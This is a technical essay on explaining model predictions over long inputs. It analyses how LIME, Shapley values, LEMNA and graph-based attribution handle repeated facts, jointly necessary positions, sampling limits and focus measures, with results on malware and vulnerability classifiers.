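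Copies are common in the kinds of document that analysts care about. About 20% of the test questions from one benchmark had an exact copy outside the listed source, including 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. These figures may be underestimates, because an AI model did the original annotation and two human reviewers each found copies in 2 of 15 questions that it had marked as having none.

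The mistake can lead a system to withhold a correct, well-supported answer. Yuan and colleagues' EVICT, for example, masks the region that a model cites as its source and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If the same fact also appears elsewhere in the text, the answer may stay the same even though the cited region supports it.

The obvious solution is to mask all copies together, provided the analyst can find them. Yuan and colleagues masked automatically detected copies and closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated one. The cruder rule of masking every occurrence of a key string lowered survival at least as much but covered three times the area. This may remove much more than the fact, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

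In a text of 10,000 positions, the ten top-ranked words may cover only one statement of a fact that also appears elsewhere. Removing them then has no effect, just as it would if the explanation were wrong. The sufficiency test can help separate the two cases. If the model still answers "Illinois" when given only the ten words, but not when given an empty text, the words are enough for the answer and the analyst should search for a copy. No combination of removals can show which copy the model used, because either copy alone would have produced the same output.

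## How importance is divided among positions that depend on one another

When the effect of one position depends on which others are present, an explanation that gives each position a single number has to divide the shared effect among them. The governing-law clause that the contract repeats on its last page is one example. The numbers therefore depend on the explanation method as well as on the model.

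### Three meanings of "correlated"

Writers on explanation methods use "correlated" for three different relationships between positions. Positions may co-occur in real data. For example, "law" often follows "governing" in contracts, whatever a model does with the two words. Positions may also be redundant, meaning any one of them is sufficient for the model's output, or joint, meaning all of them are needed. Redundancy and joint dependence are facts about one model's output on one input, and they cannot be inferred from the training data. Two words may contribute separately to the output even if they always appear together, or be joint even if they rarely do.

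When features occur together, the ones a model relies on can vary between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of features is faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. The proof assumes only the "Rashomon property", roughly that several models can fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. For example, if two instructions always occur together in malware, a classifier may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after another. An explanation can be correct for either classifier, but an analyst should not expect it to still hold after retraining.

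LIME picks the words to remove regardless of what they are, so words that often occur together do not become collinear in its regression. The regression can separate "governing" from "law" as readily as any other two words. In a long text, the mask entries of any two words have a correlation of about 1/3, because a perturbation that removes many words is likely to remove both. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the regression has a single solution despite this correlation. Its coefficients can still be noisy if there are too few samples.

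Perturbing dependent words separately creates unnatural inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on two numbers and their product. Changing the product alone creates an input that could never occur in the data. The paper also cites Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unnatural ones that KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair.

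### Any of these, or all of these

Suppose an input has thousands of positions, but only $m$ of them matter. In the redundant case, the output is 1 if at least one of the $m$ positions is present. In the joint case, it is 1 only if all $m$ are present. In both cases, the full input gives 1, the empty input gives 0, and the analyst can run unlimited perturbations. The table shows the weight of each of the $m$ positions. These figures are original calculations, not published results.

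| Method | Dependence | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | redundant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | joint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Linear fit, each position kept with probability ½ | either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Linear fit, LIME's masks, no closeness weight | either | 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

Leave-one-out gives redundant positions zero because another one is always there to take over. It gives every joint position the full effect.

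The Shapley value averages the rise in output when a position is added, over random orders of adding positions. The output rises when the first of $m$ redundant positions is added, or when the last of $m$ joint positions is added. Each position is as likely as the others to be first or last, so its average rise is $1/m$ in both cases.

If each mask keeps every position independently with probability one half, the least-squares weight of a position is the average output with it minus the average output without it. With a joint position present, the output is 1 only when the other $m-1$ are also present, which happens with probability $2^{-(m-1)}$, and without it the output is always 0. With a redundant position present, the output is always 1, and without it the output is 0 only when the other $m-1$ are also missing, again with probability $2^{-(m-1)}$. The weight is therefore $2^{-(m-1)}$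 in both cases.

LIME's own masks give different weights because light and heavy cuts are equally common among them. For a long text without closeness weighting, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives word $j$ approximately the weight

$$b_j\approx 3\Big(\mathbb E[f\mid j\text{ kept}]-\frac1n\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb E[f\mid k\text{ kept}]\Big).$$

It compares the average output over perturbations that contain word $j$ with the same average for a typical other word. In a long text, the model uses almost none of the other words, so the typical one has no effect on the output.

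Let $u$ be the share of words that a perturbation keeps, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A perturbation keeps $m$ given words with probability $\int_0^1 u^m\,du=1/(m+1)$ and a single given word with probability ½. In the joint case, the average output when word $j$ is present is therefore $2/(m+1)$. When an unused word is present, the output is 1 only if the perturbation keeps that word and all $m$ joint ones, so the average is $2/(m+2)$. Hence

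$$b_j\approx 3\left(\frac{2}{m+1}-\frac{2}{m+2}\right)=\frac{6}{(m+1)(m+2)}.$$

In the redundant case, the average is 1 when word $j$ is present. A perturbation keeps a given unused word but removes all $m$ redundant ones with probability $\int_0^1 u(1-u)^m\,du=1/((m+1)(m+2))$, so the average when an unused word is present is $1-2/((m+1)(m+2))$. Three times the difference is again $6/((m+1)(m+2))$.

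An unused word gets a weight of zero in this limit because its average equals that of a typical word. Dependence between positions therefore shrinks the weights of the positions that matter, but with enough samples it does not move weight to unused ones.

The joint result agrees with the closed form that Mardaoui and Garreau derive for a model that checks whether several words are all present. They don't treat redundant words separately, but they prove that LIME's limiting weights for a sum of two models are the sums of the weights for each model. With $z_i$ equal to 1 when word $i$ is present, the model for a redundant pair is $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$. The first word receives 1 from the first term, 0 from the second and −0.5 from the third, for the total of 0.5 in the table.

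The two cases coincide because these methods treat keeping and removing symmetrically, and exchanging kept and removed positions turns "any of these" into "all of these". LIME's closeness weight breaks the symmetry by favouring nearly complete texts. At the default bandwidth and in the same long-text limit, each word gets about 0.63 in a joint pair and 0.37 in a redundant pair. For groups of seven words, the weights are about 0.15 and 0.02. These weights are somewhat closer to the leave-one-out effects, but a weight of 0.37 could still belong either to one word of a redundant pair or to a word that independently adds 0.37.

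A text classifier's encoding can also make words depend on one another. Mardaoui and Garreau study classifiers that represent words by TF-IDF, a value that is high for words frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. They scale the vector of values to length 1, so removing some words raises the values of the rest. Even when the model is linear in these values, LIME gives each word a weight about 1.36 times its actual contribution (its coefficient times its value). The factor is the same for every word, so their ranking doesn't change, but the weights add up to about a third more than the output they are supposed to explain.

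### Opposite rules with the same scores

Real decisions mix redundant and joint positions. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models accepts a restaurant review if it contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times on a review with 35 distinct words. The weights matched their theory, and "food" had the largest. In the limit without closeness weighting, the formula above gives "food" a weight of 0.7 and each of the other two words 0.2.

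Kumar and colleagues discuss a rule with the opposite structure, taken from the literature on how people explain things. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it carries at least one of two mutations. Treating the three conditions as positions in a long input gives these scores:

| Score | "food" | "about", "everything" | Temperature | Each mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, long-text limit | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
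| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Fall when it alone is removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise when it alone is kept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME and the Shapley value return identical lists for the two rules, even though the word "food" is sufficient but can be removed without changing the output, while the temperature is necessary but has no effect by itself. A single score per position cannot show whether any one of the positions is enough or all of them are needed, even when the ranking is sensible and the sampling is perfect.

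Scoring each position twice, once for removing it and once for keeping only it, distinguishes "food" from the temperature. It also distinguishes purely redundant positions, which score 0 for removal and 1 for keeping, from purely joint ones, which score 1 and 0. But the mutations score 0 on both, just like a position that the model ignores. The averaging methods handle this case better because they include contexts in which one mutation is missing and the temperature is right, so they give the mutations some weight.

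An analyst can also measure the interaction between two positions directly:

$$I_{ij}=v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})-v(D\setminus\{j\})+v(D\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

The interaction between two positions is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. Removing two positions from the full input gives an interaction of +1 for a joint pair and −1 for a redundant pair. With seven redundant positions, however, it gives 0 for every pair, because five others remain. Adding two positions to an empty input instead gives −1 for seven redundant positions and 0 for seven joint ones. The right test therefore depends on how many positions belong together, which the analyst doesn't know beforehand.

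The number of tests is another obstacle, since 10,000 positions form about 50 million pairs. Methods such as SPEX search for the few interactions that matter instead of testing every pair. LEMNA's fused lasso partly accounts for dependence by making the weights of neighbouring positions more similar, but it still gives one number per position.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Two sets of theorems put these difficulties in general form. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study models that compute their output as a sum of contributions from parts of the input. If $\alpha_i$ is the contribution of group $G_i$, the insertion error for a set $S$ of features is

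$$\Big|f^*(x_S)-f^*(0)-\sum_{G_i\subseteq S}\alpha_i\Big|,$$

where $f^*$ is the function to reproduce and $x_S$ the input with everything outside $S$ set to zero. When each group is a single feature, this is the error of an additive explanation.

The theorem by You and colleagues concerns a function that adds two products of features, with a third of all $d$ features in both products. They call these features correlated, but in the terms used above they are joint. No choice of single-feature contributions can bring the total error over all subsets below a certain bound. Using a numerical solver, they find that this bound grows roughly exponentially with $d$, and they conclude that models with one contribution per feature are fundamentally unable to represent high-dimensional data.

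The exponential growth in total error is less damaging than it sounds, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With 30 features, setting every contribution to zero gives a total error of 2,048 across more than a billion subsets, so the average error is tiny. However, all of the error falls on inputs that keep at least two-thirds of their features, including the intact input that the analyst wants explained.

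You and colleagues also prove that using groups of positions removes the error altogether. A function that is a sum of products needs at most one group per product, so seven joint positions need a single group with a weight of 1. Seven redundant positions need 127 groups, because "any of these seven" written as a sum of products has 127 terms with alternating signs, and no smaller set of groups reproduces it exactly under the insertion rule. A list of 127 positive and negative weights would be faithful, but few readers would recognise the simple rule behind it.

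In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from the scores alone. They consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

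The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether it rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Tossing a coin already achieves equality. The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input and any desired score by changing the model's behaviour far from the input, where the baseline lies. This affects the score but not the local behaviour.

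The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values (or at least more than a few), that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain suitable piecewise linear functions. Neural networks meet the last condition. A mask entry has only two values, so the theorem as proved does not cover the removal of words. However, the example of $m$ positions leads to a similar conclusion for Shapley values of masks. The redundant and the joint model have the same scores and the same outputs on the full and empty inputs, but removing one position changes the output of only one of them. A rule that uses only those scores cannot do better than guessing which model's output will change.

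A worst-case proof doesn't establish how often trained models behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the importance scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. Both tasks concern small changes in a feature's value, which suits local methods, so the results don't establish that LIME is better at finding decisive words.

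They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. For continuous features, this can take many runs. In their worked example, checking ten features for sensitivity takes roughly 20,000, even with a limit on how fast the output may change. For a mask, one run can be enough. An analyst who wants to know whether the answer would change without one clause can remove the clause and run the model once. Masking also takes many runs when the analyst has to work out which of the $2^n$ possible combinations to try.

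### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values have drawn more criticism than other scores, partly because their mathematical properties have made them popular. Kumar and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that a fair division of a payoff answers the questions people ask about a model. Their first objection concerns how to fill in the features outside the set $S$. A conditional method uses values that usually occur with those of the kept features, so a feature the model ignores can receive credit because it helps to predict one the model uses. An interventional method fills in values without regard to the kept features, which avoids this problem but produces the unnatural inputs described earlier.

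Defenders had already disagreed about whether to give indirect credit. Kumar and colleagues report that Adler and colleagues consider it useful for discovering that a model relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic, as in redlining. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. An analyst who wants to know which instructions a classifier uses has good reason to side with Merrick and Taly. Replacing removed positions with a fixed token guarantees that a position the classifier ignores gets zero credit, but it does not prevent unnatural inputs.

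The second objection is that the scores depend on what counts as a separate feature. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact duplicate of one feature can change the scores of the others, even though the model behaves the same on all realistic data. Suppose the Illinois sentence read "Illinois law governs and controls this agreement", and either verb alone had the same effect on the model as "governs" had in the original. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the redundant verb makes the place name look more important, raising the Shapley value of "Illinois" from 0.60 to 0.67. The two verbs get 0.07 each, or 0.13 together, whereas "governs" alone had 0.20.

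Frye and colleagues had proposed using causal knowledge in such cases. If one feature is known to derive from another, the calculation considers only orders in which the source comes first, so a fully redundant copy gets zero importance. Kumar and colleagues see the result's dependence on the analyst's knowledge as a significant limitation. It would also be hard to say which of two verbs in a contract causes the other.

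Kumar and colleagues' third objection concerns functions that multiply their inputs. If the features are independent and average zero, each of the $d$ features in a product gets the score $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. They trace this to the additivity axiom, which requires a feature's score in a sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each. The objection is weaker for masks, where joint words are either present or absent. If all of them are equally necessary, equal shares are reasonable. The harm comes when a reader takes a share of 1/7 to mean that a word hardly matters, even though removing it would reverse the decision.

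Later critics have focused on yes-or-no functions. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

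A position's Shapley value can be zero because its effects cancel. If a model correctly handles a clause with two negations, removing either one flips the answer, while removing both restores it. Each negation raises the output when the two are restored in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Such cancellation cannot occur if the replacement value is fixed and the output is always 0 or 1 and never falls when a position is restored. Under those conditions, every position in at least one smallest sufficient set has a positive value, and every other position has a value of zero. The critique is therefore most relevant to texts with negations, exceptions and carve-outs, which are common in contracts.

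### Text that the model has written itself

When a language model reasons step by step, its later sentences also depend on its earlier ones. Suppose a prompt states that a box holds 6 pens, that Ann buys 4 boxes, and that a pen costs 2 dollars. The model writes "Ann has 24 pens" and then "She pays 48 dollars". If the first sentence is kept in place, removing the size of the box from the prompt may hardly affect the second, because the first already gives the number of pens.

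Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), published in December 2025, for this situation. The usual approach scores the prompt's direct influence on the sentence to be explained and ignores influence that passes through earlier generated sentences. CAGE first uses any existing method, such as removing one sentence at a time, to score the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one. If $T_{ij}$ is the influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1:

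$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k\max(T_{ik},0)}.$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the strengths of the links in a graph that always runs from earlier to later sentences. CAGE multiplies the strengths along each path and adds up the paths:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because no path can return to an earlier sentence. The explanation consists of the entries of $Y$ in the row of the explained sentence and the columns of the prompt.

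In the pen example, suppose "Ann has 24 pens" depends equally (0.5 each) on the first two prompt sentences, which give the box size and the number of boxes. Suppose also that the final answer depends on the price with weight 0.4 and on "Ann has 24 pens" with weight 0.6. Of the prompt sentences, only the price then has a nonzero direct score. CAGE splits the 0.6 equally between the first two sentences, so the box size and the number of boxes each get 0.3 and the price gets 0.4.

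Walker and Ewetz tested five scoring methods with and without the graph, on four Llama and Qwen models and three datasets: arithmetic problems, questions that require several facts, and repeating facts from a list. They used two versions of the deletion test, one of which also accounts for the size of the scores. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with an average improvement of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets. The 40% in the paper's abstract refers to attribution coverage, not deletion.

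The comparisons reuse models and examples, so the 120 wins are not independent, and some margins are negligible. When sentence removal was the scoring method, the larger Qwen model's area under the deletion curve for the multi-fact questions improved from 0.305 to 0.230. With another method, on the fact-repetition task, the area fell from 0.185 to 0.184. Walker and Ewetz also did not compare CAGE with local surrogates, so the results can't show whether it beats a LIME-style fit to the whole response.

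Multiplying influences along a path and discarding negative scores are both assumptions about how the model works. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation. They also used 100 questions to test the graph without its constraints. With sentence removal and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, dropping the rescaling worsened the deletion score from 0.186 to 0.212, and also allowing negative scores worsened it to 0.214. With a method based on attention and gradients, dropping only the rescaling improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

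The graph can also amplify a mistake in the scores it starts from. Suppose the pen problem states the size of the box twice. Removing either statement leaves "Ann has 24 pens" as probable as before, so sentence removal scores both at zero. The rescaling then assigns all the influence on "Ann has 24 pens" to the number of boxes. In the final explanation, the number of boxes gets 0.6, the price 0.4 and the size of the box 0, although the model could not have calculated the answer without that size.

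## Why explanations of long inputs lose focus

CAGE's explanation of the pen problem left out a number that the model needed. Explanations of long inputs more often have the opposite fault, giving noticeable weight to so many positions that a reader can't pick out the ones that decided the outcome. Sometimes the spread is correct because the model uses thousands of positions. In other cases it comes from the way the analyst drew the masks or fitted the surrogate. The weights look much the same either way, so the analyst needs a way to measure focus and then a way to find out why it is low.

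### Measuring focus

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, measure focus with a curve they call mass around zero, or MAZ. They scale the weights of one explanation to the range from −1 to 1 and draw a normalised histogram $h$ of the results. The curve gives the fraction of positions whose scaled weight lies within a distance $r$ of zero:

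$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r)=\int_{-r}^{r}h(x)\,dx,\qquad r\in[0,1].$$

In a focused explanation nearly all weights are close to zero, so the curve rises steeply at the start and then stays flat. The area under the curve condenses it into one number. If scaling means dividing by the largest absolute weight, and $\tilde w_i$ is the scaled weight of position $i$, the area works out as

$$\int_0^1\mathrm{MAZ}(r)\,dr=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\tilde w_i|.$$

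An area of 0.7 therefore means that the average position has 30% of the weight of the strongest one.

Two simpler measures are the number of positions whose scaled weight exceeds a threshold such as 0.2, and the share of the total weight held by the top $k$ positions:

$$S_k=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}|w_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|}.$$

The measures can conflict. Suppose one explanation of 10,000 positions gives ten of them a weight of 1 and the rest 0.01 each, while another gives 110 positions a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Both have a MAZ area of 0.989 and a top-ten share of 9%. But ten positions pass the threshold in the first explanation and 110 in the second.

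MAZ also measures sparsity as a fraction of the features, but the effort of reading an explanation depends on how many are highlighted. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* that highlighting 10 of 100 features is as sparse as highlighting 50 of 500, although ten are far easier to read. Over 520,000 positions, even an area of 0.999 leaves as much total weight as 520 positions at the maximum. For a reader who will look at ten positions, the number of positions above a threshold is more useful, unless one unusually large weight has pushed all the others below it.

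### When the model really uses many positions

A faithful explanation can have almost no focus, as with the malware classifier that responded to padding. The explanation gave 1,000 bytes equal weight, so the top ten held only 1% of the total, and better sampling or fitting would not shorten the list. An analyst can recognise this case because the weights stay the same in a second run, and removing any twenty padding bytes lowers the output by 0.2, as the weights predict.

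Splitting weight among seven dependent positions has a milder effect. With enough samples, the explanation lists seven positions instead of one, so it loses little focus. But splitting also makes each real weight smaller, and small weights are hard to tell from chance when the analyst has few samples.

### Too few samples

Suppose a 6,000-word contract contains seven copies of the decisive word. The model outputs 1 if at least one copy remains and 0 otherwise. An analyst runs the model on 1,000 masks that each keep a word with probability one half, then scores each word by the average output when it is kept minus the average output when it is removed. The figures below are original calculations for this simple score, not published results.

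A mask removes all seven copies with probability 1/128, so about 8 of the 1,000 masks do so, and only those 8 return 0. Each irrelevant word has a 1/256 chance of also being missing from all 8, so about 23 of the 5,993 irrelevant words will score as high as the real copies. A list of the top ten words would then contain only about two real copies on average.

About 2,150 more irrelevant words are missing from five, six or seven of the 8 masks, which gives them at least a quarter of the top score. A reader using the threshold of 0.2 would see about 2,200 words in a contract where only seven matter. The MAZ area would be 0.73. A second run would draw different masks and give high scores to different irrelevant words, so the two top-ten lists would typically share at most one word.

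More masks solve the problem, but the number needed depends on what the analyst wants. About 1,700 masks would be enough to get the ranking right, with fewer than one irrelevant word on average tying with the real copies. Clearing the irrelevant words from the list of words above 0.2 would take about 41,000 masks.

Liu and colleagues call this cause "attribution dilution". They argue that the number of samples must grow with the number of positions, and that otherwise the estimated weights vary so much that the explanation looks like noise. That is true of an ordinary regression without a penalty, which needs at least as many masks as it has coefficients. For the simple difference in averages, length matters less. With $m$ redundant or $m$ joint positions and $N$ half-masks, the score of a real position is

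$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{2^m-1}}$$

times the standard deviation of the scores that irrelevant positions get by chance. The largest of 6,000 chance scores is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 520,000 is about 4.7. Making the input almost ninety times longer therefore raises the bar only a little, while each additional dependent position roughly doubles the number of masks needed. With 500 masks, a single decisive position would score 22 standard deviations and stand out easily among half a million. Seven redundant copies would score 2 and disappear.

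Real models are noisier, because many other words also affect the output. Still, the calculation suggests that long inputs are hard to explain partly because they tend to repeat facts and spread conditions over several places. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Plain LIME with 1,000 perturbations had an AOPC of 0 on contracts and on scientific papers, so removing the 100 words it ranked highest changed nothing. An explanation computed on a cheaper model with 10,000 perturbations also scored 0 when they tested it on the target model. Either too few samples or repeated facts, which a deletion test can miss, would produce these zeros. On film reviews averaging 228 words, restricting the perturbations to a well-chosen subset of the words improved AOPC by only 11.4% on average, which is consistent with short texts being less affected.

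### The penalty and the masks

Fitting the surrogate can by itself also spread the weight across many words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* describes how the LIME software, by default, fits its weights by ridge regression, which adds the term $\lambda\sum_i b_i^2$ to the error it minimises. Because the weights are squared, one large weight adds more to this term than several small ones with the same total. A single weight of 1 adds $\lambda$, while two weights of 0.5 together add $\lambda/2$. With 6,000 words and only 1,000 masks, many sets of weights fit the outputs exactly, and ridge regression favours the one with the smallest sum of squares.

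If the output depends on only one word and the penalty is very small, 1,000 half-masks give that word a weight of about 1,000/6,000, or 0.17, instead of 1. The other 5,999 weights are a mix of positive and negative values and average about 0.004 in absolute value. The decisive word ranks first, and no other word has more than a fifth of its weight, yet it holds less than 1% of the total absolute weight. These figures are again original calculations. An analyst who drew a heat map of all the weights would think the explanation had failed, even though it ranks the right word first. LEMNA's fused lasso instead spreads weight among neighbours.

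Masks can also fail by removing too much. If a decision needs twenty positions together, a mask that removes half the input keeps all twenty about once in a million draws. The model would give the same output for a thousand such masks, so the regression would have no variation to explain. LIME varies the number of words it removes, so about 1 in 21 of its masks would keep all twenty. Those masks keep about 95% of the text on average, so they also keep nearly all the irrelevant words.

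Heavily cut texts influence LIME's results. *LIPEx* (2023), which proposes an alternative to LIME, reports that LIME's top features change rapidly when the experimenters allow only perturbations close to the original text. They also reduced the number of perturbations as they narrowed the range, so part of the change may come from smaller samples.

### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues' study remains a key piece of evidence on very long inputs. They rebuilt four neural networks, each with four to six layers:

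| System | Task | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | thousands of features from an app's manifest and code |
| Mimicus+ | malicious PDF files | 135 features of the document |
| DAMD | Android malware | raw bytecode, up to about 520,000 instructions |
| VulDeePecker | vulnerable C/C++ code | 50 tokens |

Warnecke and colleagues explained each network's predictions with three methods that only query the model (LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP) and three that use its internals (plain gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)). LIME and LEMNA used 500 perturbations per explanation. For the deletion test, they removed the top positions step by step and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score, so lower is better, unlike with AOPC. The table lists this deletion area first and the MAZ area second. A higher MAZ area means a more focused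 explanation.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 / 0.757 | 0.257 / 0.752 | 0.919 / 0.833 | 0.571 / 0.745 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 / 0.681 | 0.405 / 0.727 | 0.983 / 0.625 | 0.764 / 0.416 |
| SHAP | 0.891 / 0.783 | 0.565 / 0.716 | 0.966 / 0.713 | 0.869 / 0.813 |
| Gradients | 0.472 / 0.846 | 0.213 / 0.856 | 0.858 / 0.949 | 0.856 / 0.816 |
| IG | 0.446 / 0.847 | 0.206 / 0.858 | 0.499 / 0.999 | 0.574 / 0.839 |
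| LRP | 0.474 / 0.846 | 0.213 / 0.856 | 0.504 / 0.964 | 0.625 / 0.827 |

The difference is largest on DAMD. For one app from the GoldDream malware family, LRP's explanation had 14 instructions above 0.2, few enough to read one by one, while LEMNA's had 2,048. LRP highlighted a sequence from a method that intercepts text messages and phone calls, and LEMNA highlighted every instruction in the same stretch of code.

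The deletion areas suggest that LEMNA's spread was unfaithful, rather than a sign that the network used thousands of instructions. Removing the instructions that IG ranked highest cut the score sharply (area 0.499), so a good part of the decision depended on positions that a focused explanation could find. Removing LEMNA's top instructions changed almost nothing (area 0.983). Explanations can also be focused without being faithful, as plain gradients were on DAMD. Their explanations were very focused (0.949), but removing their top instructions lowered the score only a little (area 0.858).

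LIME's MAZ area of 0.833 on DAMD is within the range that random weights would produce. If each weight were drawn independently from a normal distribution, the area would be between 0.80 and 0.84 for any input of 10,000 to 520,000 positions. This match doesn't prove that LIME's weights were noise, but the comparison between repeated runs also suggests that they were.

For that comparison, Warnecke and colleagues explained the same inputs three times and measured how far the top lists agreed. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the top $k$ positions in two runs, the overlap is

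$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k}.$$

They used $k=50$ for DAMD and $k=10$ elsewhere. The last column gives the average time per explanation on DAMD, excluding the time to create the perturbations and run the network on them.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Time on DAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.391 | 0.454 | 0.017 | 0.411 | 0.74 s |
| LEMNA | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.047 | 0.405 | 686 s |
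| SHAP | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.148 | 0.477 | 45 s |
| Gradients, IG, LRP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.015–0.027 s |

On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared on average fewer than one of their top 50 instructions, so an analyst who reran it would get an almost entirely different list. Two runs of LEMNA shared between two and three on average, and two runs of SHAP about seven. LEMNA was also slow, taking more than eleven minutes per app on average and about an hour for the largest.

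### Explanations that contradict each other

On VulDeePecker's short snippets, disagreement about direction was a bigger problem than lack of focus. In one snippet, LRP counted two variables as evidence for a vulnerability, while LIME counted them as evidence against it. LEMNA's explanation was too blurred to help.

In another example, a program reserves room for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it. IG gave high weight to `wmemset`, a call that fills the source text. LIME marked that call as evidence against a vulnerability and highlighted `memmove`, the call that does the faulty copying. A programmer would find LIME's explanation more plausible, but that doesn't show which explanation describes the network. The deletion test doesn't settle this either, because the average scores of LIME and IG on this system are nearly the same, at 0.571 and 0.574.

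Four years later, in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) found similar conflicts in the same kind of data. In one snippet, one method gave the function `wcscpy` a positive weight, another gave it a negative weight, and a third gave it a weight near zero. They also found that deletion tests can be unreliable. On one VulDeePecker example, removing the 20% of words that two explanation methods ranked highest lowered the score by about 72%, but removing a random 20% lowered it by 88%. They observed the same problem on DAMD, although it was less severe than on images.

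This weakens any ranking that lacks a random baseline, though it weakens Warnecke and colleagues' result on DAMD less. LIME's lists there were close to random from one run to the next, so they happen to serve as a rough baseline, and removing the features they listed barely lowered the score.

### When no removal changes the answer

Perturbation-based methods return nothing useful for some inputs. Warnecke and colleagues show a harmless Android app for which SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero. They trace such results to perturbations that almost never change the label. A few features make an app look malicious, so removing them from malware changes its label to harmless, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious.

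They treated an input as unexplainable if fewer than 5% of its perturbations received the opposite label. In their table, only 24.2% of harmless apps in Drebin+ and 5.9% in DAMD met the 5% threshold, compared with 97.1% and 94.8% of malicious apps. Across the four systems, about a third of all inputs did not meet it. The figures in the paper's text differ somewhat, including 32.6% and 2.8% for the harmless apps, but the pattern is the same.

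The 5% rule misses inputs whose label changes under almost every perturbation. If 99% of the perturbations of a malicious file are classified as harmless, the file passes the rule, although the labels vary as little as they would if only 1% were.

A list of zeros can be a faithful explanation, even if it is called degenerate. If the network labels an app harmless whatever features the analyst removes, even all of them, then no removal matters, and the Shapley values would also sum to about zero. The analyst learns little from the list because explaining why an app is harmless means identifying what is absent from it. Adding suspicious features would be a better experiment. A list of zeros after only a few hundred masks is weaker evidence, since those masks may not include the one combination that matters.

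Plain gradients did return a touchscreen requirement, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet for the same app. Warnecke and colleagues consider this combination an artefact of the training data, because all three are common in malicious apps too.

### Whether more samples would have helped

Five hundred perturbations for half a million instructions is about one per thousand instructions. The DAMD results therefore show how LIME and LEMNA perform with very few perturbations, which may not be the best they could do. It is also unclear from these results how much of the performance is due to the number of perturbations and how much to dependence between instructions, LEMNA's penalty, or masks that remove half the program.

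Results on shorter inputs suggest that the budget is only part of the explanation. VulDeePecker's snippets have 50 tokens, so LIME and LEMNA had ten perturbations per token, but two runs agreed on only about four of their top ten tokens, compared with the two expected by chance. One likely reason is that many tokens had nearly equal weights, so a little noise could reorder them.

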